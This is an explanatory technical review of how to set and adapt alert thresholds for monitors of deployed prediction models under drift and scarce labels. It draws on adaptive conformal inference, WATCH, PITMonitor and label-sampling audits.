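The usual remedy comes from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for forecasts with a margin of error. After each record, the threshold q changes to

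q + η × (a − α)

where a is 1 if the record raised an alert and 0 if it did not, and η is the step size. An alert therefore raises the threshold by η(1 − α), and a record without an alert lowers it by ηα. (As *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes, the original version adjusts the target rate instead of the threshold.)

The two movements balance when a share α of the records raises an alert. Over T records, the threshold moves by a total of η × (number of alerts − αT). If all scores lie between 0 and B, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, because no record raises an alert when the threshold is above B and every record raises one when it is below 0. Dividing the largest possible movement by ηT shows that the share of alerts differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT), a bound that appears in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). The bound holds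 for any sequence of records, even under drift. The engineer can use the rule without knowing B, as *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) points out.

With a strict target, the bound stays loose for many records. Scores on the shopping site run from 0 to 100. If η is 1 and α is 0.135 per cent, each alert raises the threshold by almost one point, and 740 records without an alert bring it back down. The bound guarantees an alert rate within 0.135 percentage points of the target only after about 75,000 records.

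A monitor's false-alarm target covers only working records, unlike a forecaster's target, which is meant to cover every record. The engineer therefore has to decide which new records may update the threshold. The table shows where the threshold would settle in the running example if 5 per cent of new records were failures and η were small.

| Records that move the threshold | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
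|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 23.9 | practically 0% | 2.7% |
| Confirmed successes only | 16.0 | 0.135% | 97.7% |
| Records without an alert only | keeps falling | rises towards 100% | rises towards 100% |

Updating on every record leads back to the α/ε bound. If only records without an alert count, nothing ever raises the threshold.

### Every episode, or successes only?

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two policies on simulated robot arms. The arms run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, is one record. The monitor computes a risk score between 0 and 1 several times during the episode and raises an alert if the score exceeds the threshold. After the episode, it receives the outcome. Conditions changed without notice every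 60 episodes, such as when the light dimmed or the camera moved.

The target was 10 per cent and η was 0.05. Under the success-only rule, a false alarm raised the threshold by 0.045, a success without an alert lowered it by 0.005, and a failing episode left it unchanged.

| Episodes that moved the threshold | False-alarm rate | Failing episodes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode | 0.5% | 29.4% |
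| Successful episodes only | 8.2% | 94.1% |

The failure share explains the low detection rate of the first policy. Once the threshold has settled, alerts make up a share α of all episodes:

(1 − ε) × false-alarm rate + ε × detection rate = α

Substituting 0.005, 0.294 and 0.10 gives a failure share ε of 33 per cent. That fits the recorded failure rates, which were 17 per cent under normal conditions and between 28 and 78 per cent under the harmful changes. With that failure share, the α/ε bound limits the detection rate to about 30 per cent.

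Under the success-only rule, the share of failures no longer affects the false-alarm rate. After N successes, that rate is within 21/N of the target, or about two percentage points after a thousand successes. This bound holds even while the score is changing, as it does here because the monitor also refits the last layer of its neural network after each episode. Before collecting any data, Jadhav and colleagues predicted that the false-alarm rate would stay near the target. Across six sets of simulated tasks, it was between 8.2 and 8.9 per cent.

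The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because failing episodes in the simulation always ran to the time limit. A monitor that looked only at elapsed time would have flagged all of them, with 10.1 per cent false alarms. On another set of tasks, Jadhav and colleagues counted only alerts raised in less time than the shortest successful episode of the same task took. By that measure, the monitor detected 48 per cent of failures. The comparison between the two policies is still fair, because both used the same kind of score and both counted late alerts.

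### Where the success-only rule fails

When the light and the objects changed at the same time, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent. Roughly half to three quarters of episodes failed in this condition, which left few successes to correct the threshold. The update rule shows how much that matters. If the threshold rises by Δ over N successes, the false-alarm rate over those successes is

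α + Δ / (ηN)

A block of 60 episodes with 78 per cent failures contains about 13 successes. If a change in conditions requires the threshold to rise by 0.1, the false-alarm rate in that block is 25 per cent. With 17 per cent failures, the block would contain about 50 successes, and the same rise would give a rate of 14 per cent. The guarantee applies to the whole stream of successes, so a high rate in one block does not violate it.

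Jadhav and colleagues could not measure a meaningful false-alarm rate on recordings of real robots. Each stream began with 15 runs of one task, ten for fitting the monitor and five for setting the first threshold. A conformal threshold with a 10 per cent target needs at least nine successes, so they set the target to 50 per cent and reported only how well the scores ranked the runs.

Even with nine successes, the threshold meets the target only on average. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that an engineer needs 29 normal records for 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is within a target of 10 per cent, and 299 for a target of 1 per cent. The same formula gives 2,218 for 0.135 per cent.

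No threshold can solve the problem of a monitor whose scores barely separate failing runs from successful ones. This problem also appeared in the real recordings, after the robot switched to another task or a new version of its model. When a failing run was compared with a successful one, a monitor with a fixed network gave the failing run the higher score only 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. Refitting the last layer from the outcomes raised this to 66 per cent.

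The success-only rule depends on correct labels. Suppose staff in the running example record one failure in ten as a success. The mislabelled failures then make up about 0.5 per cent of recorded successes, almost four times the target of 0.135 per cent, so the monitor can detect at most 26 per cent of such failures. With the robots' target of 10 per cent, the same error would do little harm, because mislabelled failures would make up only about 5 per cent of recorded successes. Jadhav and colleagues tested wrong, late and missing outcomes only in the labels used to train the score, and still used correct labels to set the threshold.

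If staff stop the robot whenever the monitor raises an alert, nobody finds out whether the episode would have succeeded. The only confirmed successes are then episodes without an alert, and each of them lowers the threshold. To avoid this, staff could let a random half of the alerted episodes continue, where that is safe, and count each false alarm among them twice.

### Leaving out records that raised an alert

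An organisation that never learns the outcomes can recompute the threshold from the records that raised no alert. A threshold set at the mean plus three standard deviations settles slightly too low, as in iterative truncation, but one set at a percentile keeps falling. If an engineer sets the threshold each day at the 99.865th percentile of the previous day's records without an alert, every recalculation excludes a few more of the highest values. After 30 recalculations on clean data, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99865³¹, or 4.1 per cent, about 30 times the target.

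*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports a related problem in a monitor that keeps its threshold fixed but compares each record with a moving reference. The monitor checks predictions of how many more flights, or cycles, a jet engine will last. It is meant to catch attackers who tamper with the sensor readings, so a record is clean if it has not been tampered with, even if the engine is wearing out.

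The check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise, and falls by at most one cycle for each cycle that passes. The monitor stores the last few predictions it accepted for that engine and subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one. If the new prediction is too far from the median of these values, the monitor rejects it and passes the case to a person. Predictions are capped at 125 cycles, and the monitor allows for engines that are still at the cap. It keeps rejected predictions out of the history so that an attack it has caught cannot distort the median.

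In a hypothetical example, the median of the last five accepted predictions implies that 80 cycles remain, and the monitor accepts differences of up to 12. The prediction model then revises its estimate to 65 for a legitimate reason. The monitor rejects the new estimate and leaves the history unchanged. One cycle later, the history implies 79 and the model predicts 64, so the monitor rejects that too. The gap stays at 15, and the rejections continue until the model's estimate moves back towards the one implied by the history. If rejected predictions entered the history, the median would move to the new level after three of them.

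Arunkumar and colleagues first set the thresholds from individual windows, each covering 30 cycles of sensor data, with a target rejection rate of 5 per cent. On simulated data from 100 engines, the monitor with a history of five predictions rejected 14.0 per cent of clean windows. For the worst-affected tenth of engines, it rejected at least a third of each engine's windows. The monitor with a history of 30 predictions rejected 2.7 per cent of clean windows, perhaps because a few unusual predictions hardly change a median of 30.

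The correction calibrates the monitor on whole engine histories:

1. Run the complete monitor, including its rule for leaving out rejected predictions, on the clean history of each of m engines.
2. Record the share of windows that it rejects for each engine.
3. Repeat this with the thresholds multiplied by various factors of 1 or more.
4. Choose the smallest factor for which (sum of the shares + 1)/(m + 1) is at most 5 per cent.

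The added 1 represents the worst case for a new engine, in which the monitor rejects all of that engine's windows. Widening the thresholds can occasionally increase rejections, because accepting one more prediction changes every later comparison. For each factor, the calculation therefore uses the highest share found at that factor or any larger one.

With 50 engines, the shares can sum to at most 0.05 × 51 − 1 = 1.55, an average of 3.1 per cent per engine. In the test, the correction widened the thresholds by 40 to 44 per cent, and the monitor with five stored predictions then rejected 3.4 per cent of clean windows.

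The guarantee assumes that new engines resemble the calibration engines over their whole histories, and it limits only the average share of rejected windows. It needs at least 19 engines for a 5 per cent target and 99 for 1 per cent. Wider thresholds also make attacks harder to detect. In simulated fleets followed until the engines failed, the correction lowered false rejections from 9.8 to 3.3 per cent but raised the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could trigger unnecessary maintenance without detection from 7.6 to 12.3 per cent. Leaving out rejected records also does not protect the history from changes too gradual for the monitor to reject.

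### Setting the threshold from recorded successes

Many robot monitors set the threshold from recorded successes before deployment and never update it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor with two scores, one for the robot's current state and one for the predicted result of its next action. Either score can raise an alert.

A successful run counts as a false alarm if a score crosses its threshold at any moment, so the best version of the method sets the thresholds from the largest deviation in each successful run. Setting separate thresholds for each moment gave a successful run many chances to trigger an alert. For one robot model, this lowered the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alert from 74 to 62 per cent.

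This approach assumes that staff labelled the recorded runs correctly and that future successes will produce similar scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their version has no guarantee for a limited number of runs. In one test, they calibrated each of two scores for 15 per cent false alarms, so the two together should give at most 30 per cent. The monitor raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs (28 per cent) with one robot model and on three of 90 with another.

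Drift breaks the assumption that future successes will look like past ones. In simulations by Jadhav and colleagues, SAFE, an earlier monitor with fixed limits, had false-alarm rates between 8.2 and 23.2 per cent, although it also used a different score.

### Using a short early window as reference

An engineer without labels can treat the first days after deployment as normal. In *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting*, Oliveira and Silva (2026) set the threshold at the largest forecasting error in the first seven days. They kept the window short to reduce the risk of including later changes in electricity use. The engineer can keep this threshold or recompute it after each retraining. Recomputing it assumes that the retrained model works properly in its first week.

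Using the maximum error makes the threshold very sensitive to failures, since a single failure can set it. If 5 per cent of hourly records were failures scattered at random, the chance of a week (168 records) without any would be about one in 5,500. The method is more plausible when failures come in rare bursts that a short window is likely to miss.

Even a clean week contains little information. Each error in this study is an average over the next 24 hours, so neighbouring values share most of their data and the week contains only about seven independent ones. The next independent value has a one in eight chance of exceeding the highest of those seven. To guard against such false alarms, Oliveira and Silva compare a 24-hour moving average of the errors with the threshold. They retrain the model only if three drift detectors raise an alert within eight days and the average stays above the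 threshold from the first alert to the last.

*SPARC* (2026) uses an even shorter reference, adapting a detector of defects in industrial images to new conditions with up to eight normal images. It suggests that engineers could use the first few images from a batch with few defects without checking each one, as long as fewer than half are likely to be defective. When half of the eight images were defective, the detector became clearly worse at locating defects, and nobody has yet tested the approach on an unfiltered stream from a deployed system. If 5 per cent of images were defective at random, only about one group of eight in 2,700 would be at least half defective. But if the format change on the shopping site had begun on the first day, all of the first eight batches would have been failures.

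## Can a monitor that follows drift still see a slow failure?

A monitor that follows drift can miss a slow failure, because a threshold that adapts to gradual changes in healthy scores also adapts to gradual failures. In the running example, with a step size of 1, a failure that raises every score by 10 points causes only about ten extra alerts in total. If the failure develops over 100 days, that is about one extra alert every ten days. Engineers cannot tell from the scores alone whether such a climb is harmless, so they need other information, most usefully the true outcomes.

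### What drift does to a fixed threshold

On the shopping site, working scores average 10 and the threshold is 16. If customers gradually view fewer pages and the average working score rises to 12, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.135 to 2.3 per cent, or from one or two false alarms a day to 23, even though the model still predicts well. If customers view more pages instead, and both working and failing scores fall by 2 points, false alarms almost disappear but the detection rate drops from 98 to 84 per cent.

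Recomputing the threshold from the log helps only if the log comes from one stable period. Suppose a site redesign halfway through the log lowers the average working score from 14 to 10, and the log contains no failures. The mean of the whole log is 12. The difference between the two halves adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 to the ordinary variance of 4, so the standard deviation is 2.83 and the Gaussian limit is 20.5. The second half alone would give a limit of 16. With the higher limit, the monitor detects 40 per cent of failures centred on 20 instead of 98 per cent. The median and the MAD give a limit of 21.3, which is no better, because neither half of the log is a minority.

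A change that raises the average causes false alarms if few of the log's records come from after the change. If the redesign had raised the average from 10 to 14, and only the last tenth of the log came from the new site, the limit would be 17.4, and about 4.5 per cent of new working records would exceed it. The Eindhoven hospital's log covered two versions of its software, so it carried the same risk.

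### How many alerts a growing failure causes

A threshold that moves after every record adjusts to such changes by itself. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, works out what this costs in missed failures. The paper is a single-author preprint with proofs and simulations but no tests on real logs. It assumes that the monitor never learns any outcomes, so every record moves the threshold q by the usual rule with step size η. Over T records, q then moves by η × (number of alerts − αT) in total. Dividing this movement by η gives the number of extra alerts, meaning those beyond the αT that the target allows:

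extra alerts = (last q − first q) / η

This identity holds for any scores, so an alert rate that stays on target shows only that the threshold has not moved far, not whether the AI system works.

Suppose a failure raises every score by δ and nobody repairs it, while a copy of the monitor receives the same scores without the failure. At first the real monitor raises more alerts than the copy, so its threshold climbs faster. Once its threshold is δ higher than the copy's, to within one step, both raise alerts equally often. By the identity, the failure has then caused δ/η extra alerts, to within one alert.

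With η = 1, a jump of 10 points on the shopping site causes ten extra alerts. If the threshold starts at 16, about seven of them come within the first 16 batches, and the rest are increasingly far apart. After that, the monitor returns to one or two alerts a day, although every batch is now a failure. Right after a repair, the threshold is still at 26, and it takes about 7,400 batches without an alert to fall back to 16. For the first four days after the repair, the monitor would miss more than half of any new failures of the same kind.

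If the scores instead climb steadily by c points per record, the threshold has to rise by c per record to keep up. On average, each record raises it by η × (alert rate − α). Setting the two equal gives

alert rate = α + c/η

The alert rate depends on how fast the scores are rising, not on how high they have already risen. The table shows a 10-point rise at different speeds, with η = 1 and a thousand batches a day. Without the failure, the site would have 1.35 alerts a day.

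| Time the scores take to rise by 10 points | Extra alerts per day | Extra alerts in total |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 10 |
| Ten days | 1 | 10 |
| 100 days | 0.1 | 10 |

The threshold rises fastest when every record raises an alert, by η(1 − α) per record. If the scores climb faster than that, the threshold falls behind and nearly every record raises an alert.

Atarmla checked these formulas in simulations with α at 10 per cent, η at 0.05 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. Jumps of 0.5 to 3 points caused 10 to 60 extra alerts, matching the formula exactly in each of 50 runs because the jumps were whole multiples of the step size. A jump of 0.53 points caused 10 or 11 extra alerts, averaging 10.52, where the formula gives 10.6. Climbs of 0.0005 to 0.008 points per record produced alert rates of 11 to 26 per cent, as predicted.

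Another simulation compared a sudden jump of 4 standard deviations with a slow climb to 8. The jump briefly raised the alert rate to 26 per cent, while the climb never raised it above 14 per cent. The simulations confirm the algebra, but they cannot show how often real failures raise every score by a constant or steadily growing amount.

### Why harmless drift can hide a failure

An engineer could look for slow climbs by counting alerts over a longer period. Atarmla shows that these counts vary less than they would if alerts were independent, because each alert raises the threshold and makes the next alert less likely. In 800 simulated records, the monitor should raise 80 alerts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 rather than the 8.5 that independence would imply. Atarmla compared two detectors that count alerts over 800 records, one using each standard deviation. Neither raised a false alarm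 in 40 runs without drift. When a climb raised the alert rate by 1.6 percentage points, the detector using 3.2 found it in every run, while the one using 8.5 found it in 12 per cent of runs.

Plotting the threshold would also reveal a climb, because the identity links changes in the threshold to the number of extra alerts. In the 100-day example, the plot would show the threshold rising from 16 to 26. But neither method shows whether a failure or harmless drift caused the climb.

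Atarmla proves that no method based on the scores alone can always tell. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate harmless drift of up to v points per record in either direction. This means that the chance of wrongly reporting a failure must stay below some limit, such as 5 per cent, under any drift of that kind. Compare two situations:

- The system works properly, and harmless drift raises the scores by v per record.
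- Harmless drift lowers the scores by v per record, while a failure raises them by 2v.

In both cases, the scores rise by v per record with the same random variation, so the monitor has the same chance of reporting a failure, at most 5 per cent, however long it runs and however large the failure becomes. For any failure that grows by up to 2v per record, some tolerated drift could hide it.

This is a worst case, as Atarmla acknowledges, because the drift has to offset half of the failure. Without drift, the monitor can still detect a failure that grows faster than v, but it can't distinguish one that grows at v or slower from drift it has to tolerate. An engineer who knows that harmless drift can only raise the scores can lower the limit from 2v to v.

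Organisations may set v without realising it when they choose the step size. With η = 1, a climb of 0.001 points per batch, or one point a day, adds only one alert a day. If the organisation accepts that as normal, drift could hide failures that grow by up to two points a day. With a smaller step, a failure causes more alerts, but the threshold takes longer to adjust to harmless changes.

The results depend on different assumptions:

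| Result | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Extra alerts equal the threshold's movement divided by η | Only that every record moves the threshold by this rule |
| A lasting jump causes about δ/η extra alerts | Also independent random variation that follows one distribution and can take any value |
| A steady climb adds alerts at a rate of c/η | The same, and a climb slower than η(1 − α) per record |
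| Drift of up to v can hide failures of up to 2v | The same random variation with and without the failure, and a limit on false alarms under every tolerated drift |

The formulas for jumps and climbs are only approximate when a monitor recomputes its threshold from a sliding window of recent records, and Atarmla does not cover monitors with several scores.

Atarmla cites Hong's *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) as an example from practice. Hong gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and found that detectors missed the corruption when it grew slowly enough. However, the detectors compared each robot's prediction errors with a fixed baseline, so their thresholds did not adapt. Each run also ended 700 steps after the corruption began, so the slowest faults may have stayed too small to detect. By contrast, one fragile robot fell quickly at one intensity, after an average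 of 25 steps and before any detector raised an alert. But it also fell in about half of the runs with almost no corruption.

An AI system that adapts to new data can also hide a change from its monitor. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) tested a classifier that keeps replacing parts of itself as the data change, alongside a monitor that adds up the classifier's errors. At the strictest setting, the monitor detected fewer than 1 per cent of changes, because the classifier adapted before the errors reached the threshold. The most sensitive setting caught large changes reliably but raised far too many false alarms when the data were noisy. Missing these changes matters less if the classifier has recovered, though staff would not learn that the data had changed.

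### Testing whether predictions have become worse

With true outcomes, the engineer can avoid this limit by testing whether the predictions have become worse instead of whether the scores have moved. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proposes such a test. The engineer first chooses how large a rise in the error rate is acceptable. The test then computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and a lower confidence bound on the live error rate, and raises an alert when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the accepted rise. If the upper bound is 11 per cent and the engineer accepts a rise of 5 percentage points, the test raises an alert once the lower bound passes 16 per cent.

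The lower bound remains valid however often the engineer checks it, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even while the data drift. The test can use outcomes that arrive late or only for some records. A slow failure that keeps growing eventually pushes the error rate past the limit, so its slowness does not prevent detection.

The test may take a long time to raise an alarm, because under drift it tracks the average error rate since deployment. Suppose the error rate is 10 per cent for 10,000 records and then jumps to 30 per cent. The average passes 16 per cent only after about 4,300 more records, even without any allowance for chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that avoids this delay by starting a new test at every record. Its guarantee concerns the average time until a false alarm, which will eventually happen.

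Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing in two stages. The first stage tests whether the data have changed, and if so, the second tests whether performance has fallen by more than an accepted amount. The first stage distinguishes three kinds of change:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while their relationship to the outcomes stays the same, such as an older group of patients.
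- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, such as more flu cases in winter.
- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, such as a new treatment that alters which patients recover.

A test for covariate shift is easy to run because it needs no outcomes, but it cannot detect concept drift. Dolin and colleagues describe the shortage of known outcomes as an open problem at every stage.

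### How WATCH allows for a change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to covariate shift but still raises an alert when predictions become worse than that shift can explain. The monitor first computes a conformal p-value for each prediction error, which is roughly the share of past errors at least as large. In a stable system, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors grow, small p-values become more common.

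The monitor uses imaginary bets to combine the p-values. The stake starts at 1, and a bet on small p-values multiplies it by 1.5 − p. The average p-value in a stable system is 0.5, so the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average, a process called a martingale. If every p-value were 0.1, each record would multiply the stake by 1.4, and it would pass 100 after 14 records. In a stable system, the probability that the stake ever reaches c is at most 1/c, so an alert at 100 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 per cent.

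A marketing campaign that brings in more older customers could trigger an alert if the model has always made larger errors for them. WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to past records that resemble the new ones. If the model is as accurate for older customers as it was before, the weighted p-values remain evenly spread. A second martingale monitors only the inputs and starts the weighting when they change. Engineers can also use it to find the cause of an alert. If the inputs haven't changed, the alert suggests concept drift. If they have, it suggests that the new inputs are too different from past records for the weights to correct.

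The guarantee holds only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed and the weights are correct. Gibbs and Candès point out in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) that weighting methods require knowing, or estimating very accurately, how much more common each kind of input has become. WATCH estimates this with a classifier, so an alert can also mean that the weights are wrong. Early versions of the WATCH paper omitted an assumption from the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues later added it and say their experiments are unaffected.

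In one experiment on medical spending data, the mix of inputs changed after 500 records without making the prediction intervals less reliable. On average over 200 runs, the unweighted martingale raised an unnecessary alert and WATCH did not. The table shows how many records the methods needed to detect harmful concept drift when each had at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

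| Data | WATCH | Unweighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weighting therefore prevents unnecessary alerts but does not speed up detection. WATCH's advantage over the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas also depends on the strict limit on false alarms. When the methods only had to average 20,000 records before a false alarm, their detection delays were nearly equal on two data sets, at 102 and 111 records for medical spending and 156 and 154 for bike rentals. On the third, WATCH took 143 records and the other test took 193.

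These delays are for a change that begins at one point in the stream, so they do not show how quickly WATCH would detect a failure that grows over months. WATCH may be weak at this because, until the inputs change, it keeps adding new records to the past ones it uses for comparison. If a slow failure left the inputs unchanged, its records would gradually become part of the comparison.

### How PITMonitor checks probability forecasts

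*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which is for models that forecast a whole probability distribution. For each record, PITMonitor computes the probability that the model gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the model's sales forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and actual sales are 110, this probability is 0.84. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its forecast probabilities match how often things happen, the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

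PITMonitor tests whether the distribution of PITs has changed since monitoring began. It ranks each new PIT among all earlier ones, turns the rank into a p-value, and uses a histogram of earlier p-values to bet on where the next one will fall. A change in the inputs raises no alert if the PITs keep the same distribution. A model that was badly calibrated from the start also raises no alert if its calibration stays the same, but either an improvement or a decline can trigger one.

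A change could begin at any record, so the monitor divides its initial stake among bets that start at each one. The bet starting at record 2,500 gets one part in 6.3 million. An alert requires a total of 20. To reach that, this bet would have to grow by a factor of 125 million, which takes 77 records at an average growth of 27 per cent per record. If the PITs are independent and their distribution stays the same, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

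Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 records before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8 per cent of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 records for a sudden change and 189 for a gradual one. When the change spread to more of the inputs in three steps, the average delay was 1,919 records, so the alert typically came after the last step.

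ADWIN, an older detector with an adjustable window of recent records, did better in this test. It raised false alarms in 0.9 per cent of streams, with average delays of 27, 27 and 115 records. But it has no guarantee for indefinite monitoring, and its low false-alarm rate applies only to these 2,500 records.

Slow failures are also difficult for PITMonitor to detect because it adds each new PIT to the set it uses to rank later ones. After 2,500 working and 2,500 failing records, failures make up half of that set, and a new failure no longer looks unusual. Farran warns that the signal may fade before the monitor raises an alert, especially when the change comes after a long stable period.

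### Fixed references and known update dates

Comparing every new record with the same reference set keeps later failures out of that set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) notes that adding new records to the reference set is especially harmful when a change comes early, because records from after the change soon make up a large part of the set.

The monitor in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) uses a fixed reference and subtracts a correction from every bet to allow for errors in that reference. With 1,000 reference records and 95 per cent confidence, a common formula for this correction lets the monitor detect only changes that move the average rank of new scores by more than 4.3 percentage points. In the running example, that is a shift of about 0.3 points in the mean. A larger reference set would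 allow the monitor to detect smaller shifts.

An earlier method with a fixed reference lost part of its stake during long quiet periods. In simulations, its median detection delay was 24 records when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 stable records. Liu and colleagues' monitor, like PITMonitor, starts a new bet at every record. In a test with 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones, it detected the corruption after a median of 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method.

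A fixed reference keeps the monitor from adapting to a slow failure, but it does not show whether a change is harmful. The false-alarm guarantee of Liu and colleagues assumes that working scores do not drift, so harmless drift will eventually cause an alert. The approach therefore suits a system whose working scores should stay the same, or can be used to decide when to collect outcomes.

Knowing the date of an update helps detect failures that begin suddenly. Suppose harmless drift on the shopping site is at most 0.001 points per batch, and the engineer compares the 100 batches before an update with the 100 after it. Drift can explain a difference of at most 0.1 points between the two averages, and chance adds a standard error of 0.28. A rise of one point is therefore very unlikely without a sudden change, and the update is the likely cause. Staff still have to find out whether the predictions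 became worse. If they did not, the engineer can set a new threshold using only records from after the update, which avoids mixing two normal ranges.

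## How can a threshold be checked when few outcomes are known?

An engineer can count alerts, label a random sample of the records that raised no alert, plant known failures, and compare the thresholds that different methods give. Only the random sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody anticipated. Finding no failures in a sample of about 300 records shows that failures make up less than 1 per cent of the records without an alert. Counting alerts requires no labels, but it can miss the heaviest contamination.

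### Comparing the alert rate with the expected rate

A threshold set from a fitted distribution has a predicted alert rate. Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017) prove in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* that if new records follow the fitted distribution, at most a share β of them have a p-value of β or less. For a continuous distribution such as the normal, the share is exactly β.

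Bridges and colleagues applied this check to a monitor of office network traffic that used a normal distribution fitted to the most typical 85 per cent of its data. With β at 1 per cent, 200 new records should have produced two alerts, but there were more than 60. They conclude that the real data have much heavier tails than the model. Some of the alerts may also have been justified, because the traffic included file sharing and network scans. Counting alerts cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

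In the running example with 5 per cent failures, the Gaussian limit of 19.4 should give 1.35 alerts per 1,000 records. It gives 31 per 1,000 in the log used to set it, so the scores clearly do not follow a single normal distribution. With 20 per cent failures, the check misses this problem because of masking: the limit is 25.4, which gives only about 0.7 alerts per 1,000. A threshold set at a percentile of the log always passes this check.

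After deployment, a rising alert rate may mean that failures have become more common. With a threshold of 16, the alert rate is 5.0 per cent when 5 per cent of records are failures and 9.9 per cent when 10 per cent are. But the alert rate would also rise by about two percentage points if the scores of working records drifted up by 2 points. Small counts also vary by chance, so a healthy site that averages 1.35 alerts a day will get five or more on about one day in 80.

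The count is more informative when the failure share is roughly known. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes a system that estimates every five minutes whether a cardiac intensive-care patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. Its alert threshold was 0.72, a constant in the software not derived from any group of patients. In a test on patients the model had not seen, 621 of 160,748 five-minute windows (0.39 per cent) reached the threshold, while about 4.4 per cent of windows came before a deterioration. By the α/ε bound, the alerts could have covered at most 8.8 per cent of the windows that came before a deterioration, and they covered 4.3 per cent.

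The model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.82, so a test of the ranking would not have revealed the problem. Boulanger used known outcomes to derive a new threshold of 0.153, which flagged 35 per cent of the windows that preceded a deterioration. About 28 per cent of the alerts at this threshold were correct.

### Sampling the records that raised no alert

If a share r of the records without an alert are failures, a random sample of n of them contains no failures with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. When a sample contains no failures, setting this probability to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper bound on r. For n = 300 the bound is 0.99 per cent, close to the 3/n given by the statisticians' "rule of three". *SignalCount* (2026), a method for estimating how many database records match a description, uses the same rule at 90 per cent confidence, where 300 records would give a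 bound of 0.77 per cent.

To plan a sample, the engineer solves for n. *SemReuse* (2026), a method for reusing stored results of language-model queries, sizes its audits this way:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − r)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the sample contains no failures even though their share is r. The table sets δ at 5 per cent. Its last column gives the sample size needed if staff decide beforehand to tolerate one failure.

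| Failure share to rule out | Records needed, no failures found | Records needed, one failure found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The size of the log hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. Staff should fix the sample size in advance, because sampling until the result looks good makes a false pass more likely. If they cannot learn the outcome of some records, the cautious choice is to count those as failures.

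A monitor can have a low detection rate even when few of the records without alerts are failures. Suppose staff have confirmed that 49 alerts at a threshold of 16 were for failures. If a sample of 300 records without alerts contains no failures, there could still be about nine missed failures among all 950 such records, so the detection rate could be as low as 84 per cent. The sample is even weaker evidence when failures are rare. If one record in 1,000 is a failure and the monitor misses all of them, a sample of 300 will still contain none 74 per cent of the time.

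For a target detection rate t and G confirmed failures, *SemReuse* sets the maximum acceptable number of misses at G(1 − t)/t. With 49 confirmed failures and a target of 95 per cent, the maximum is 2.6, so the monitor may miss two. To rule out three or more misses among 950 records, staff would have to label about 600 of them. For a month's log of 30,000 batches, about 1,100 labels would be enough, provided staff also confirm the alerts.

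### Weighting the sample towards high scores

Staff can find missed failures with fewer labels if they check the records most likely to be failures. In the running example, a threshold of 19.4 leaves 969 records without an alert, and 19 of those are failures. Nearly all 19 score above 14, as do about 22 working records. Checking the roughly 41 records between 14 and 19.4 would find nearly all the missed failures, while a random sample of 41 from the 969 would find about one.

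Staff could also check a random tenth of the 928 lower-scoring records for failures. Each record has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, so counting each failure found there as ten keeps the estimate correct on average. Staff can also remove the confirmed failures from the log before the engineer sets the next threshold.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine such weighting with strata, which are groups of similar records that each receive a share of the labels. They tested the method on a handwritten-digit classifier with an error rate of about 1 per cent. With 100 labels, the method estimated that rate with one ninth of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, which would have needed about 900 labels to do as well.

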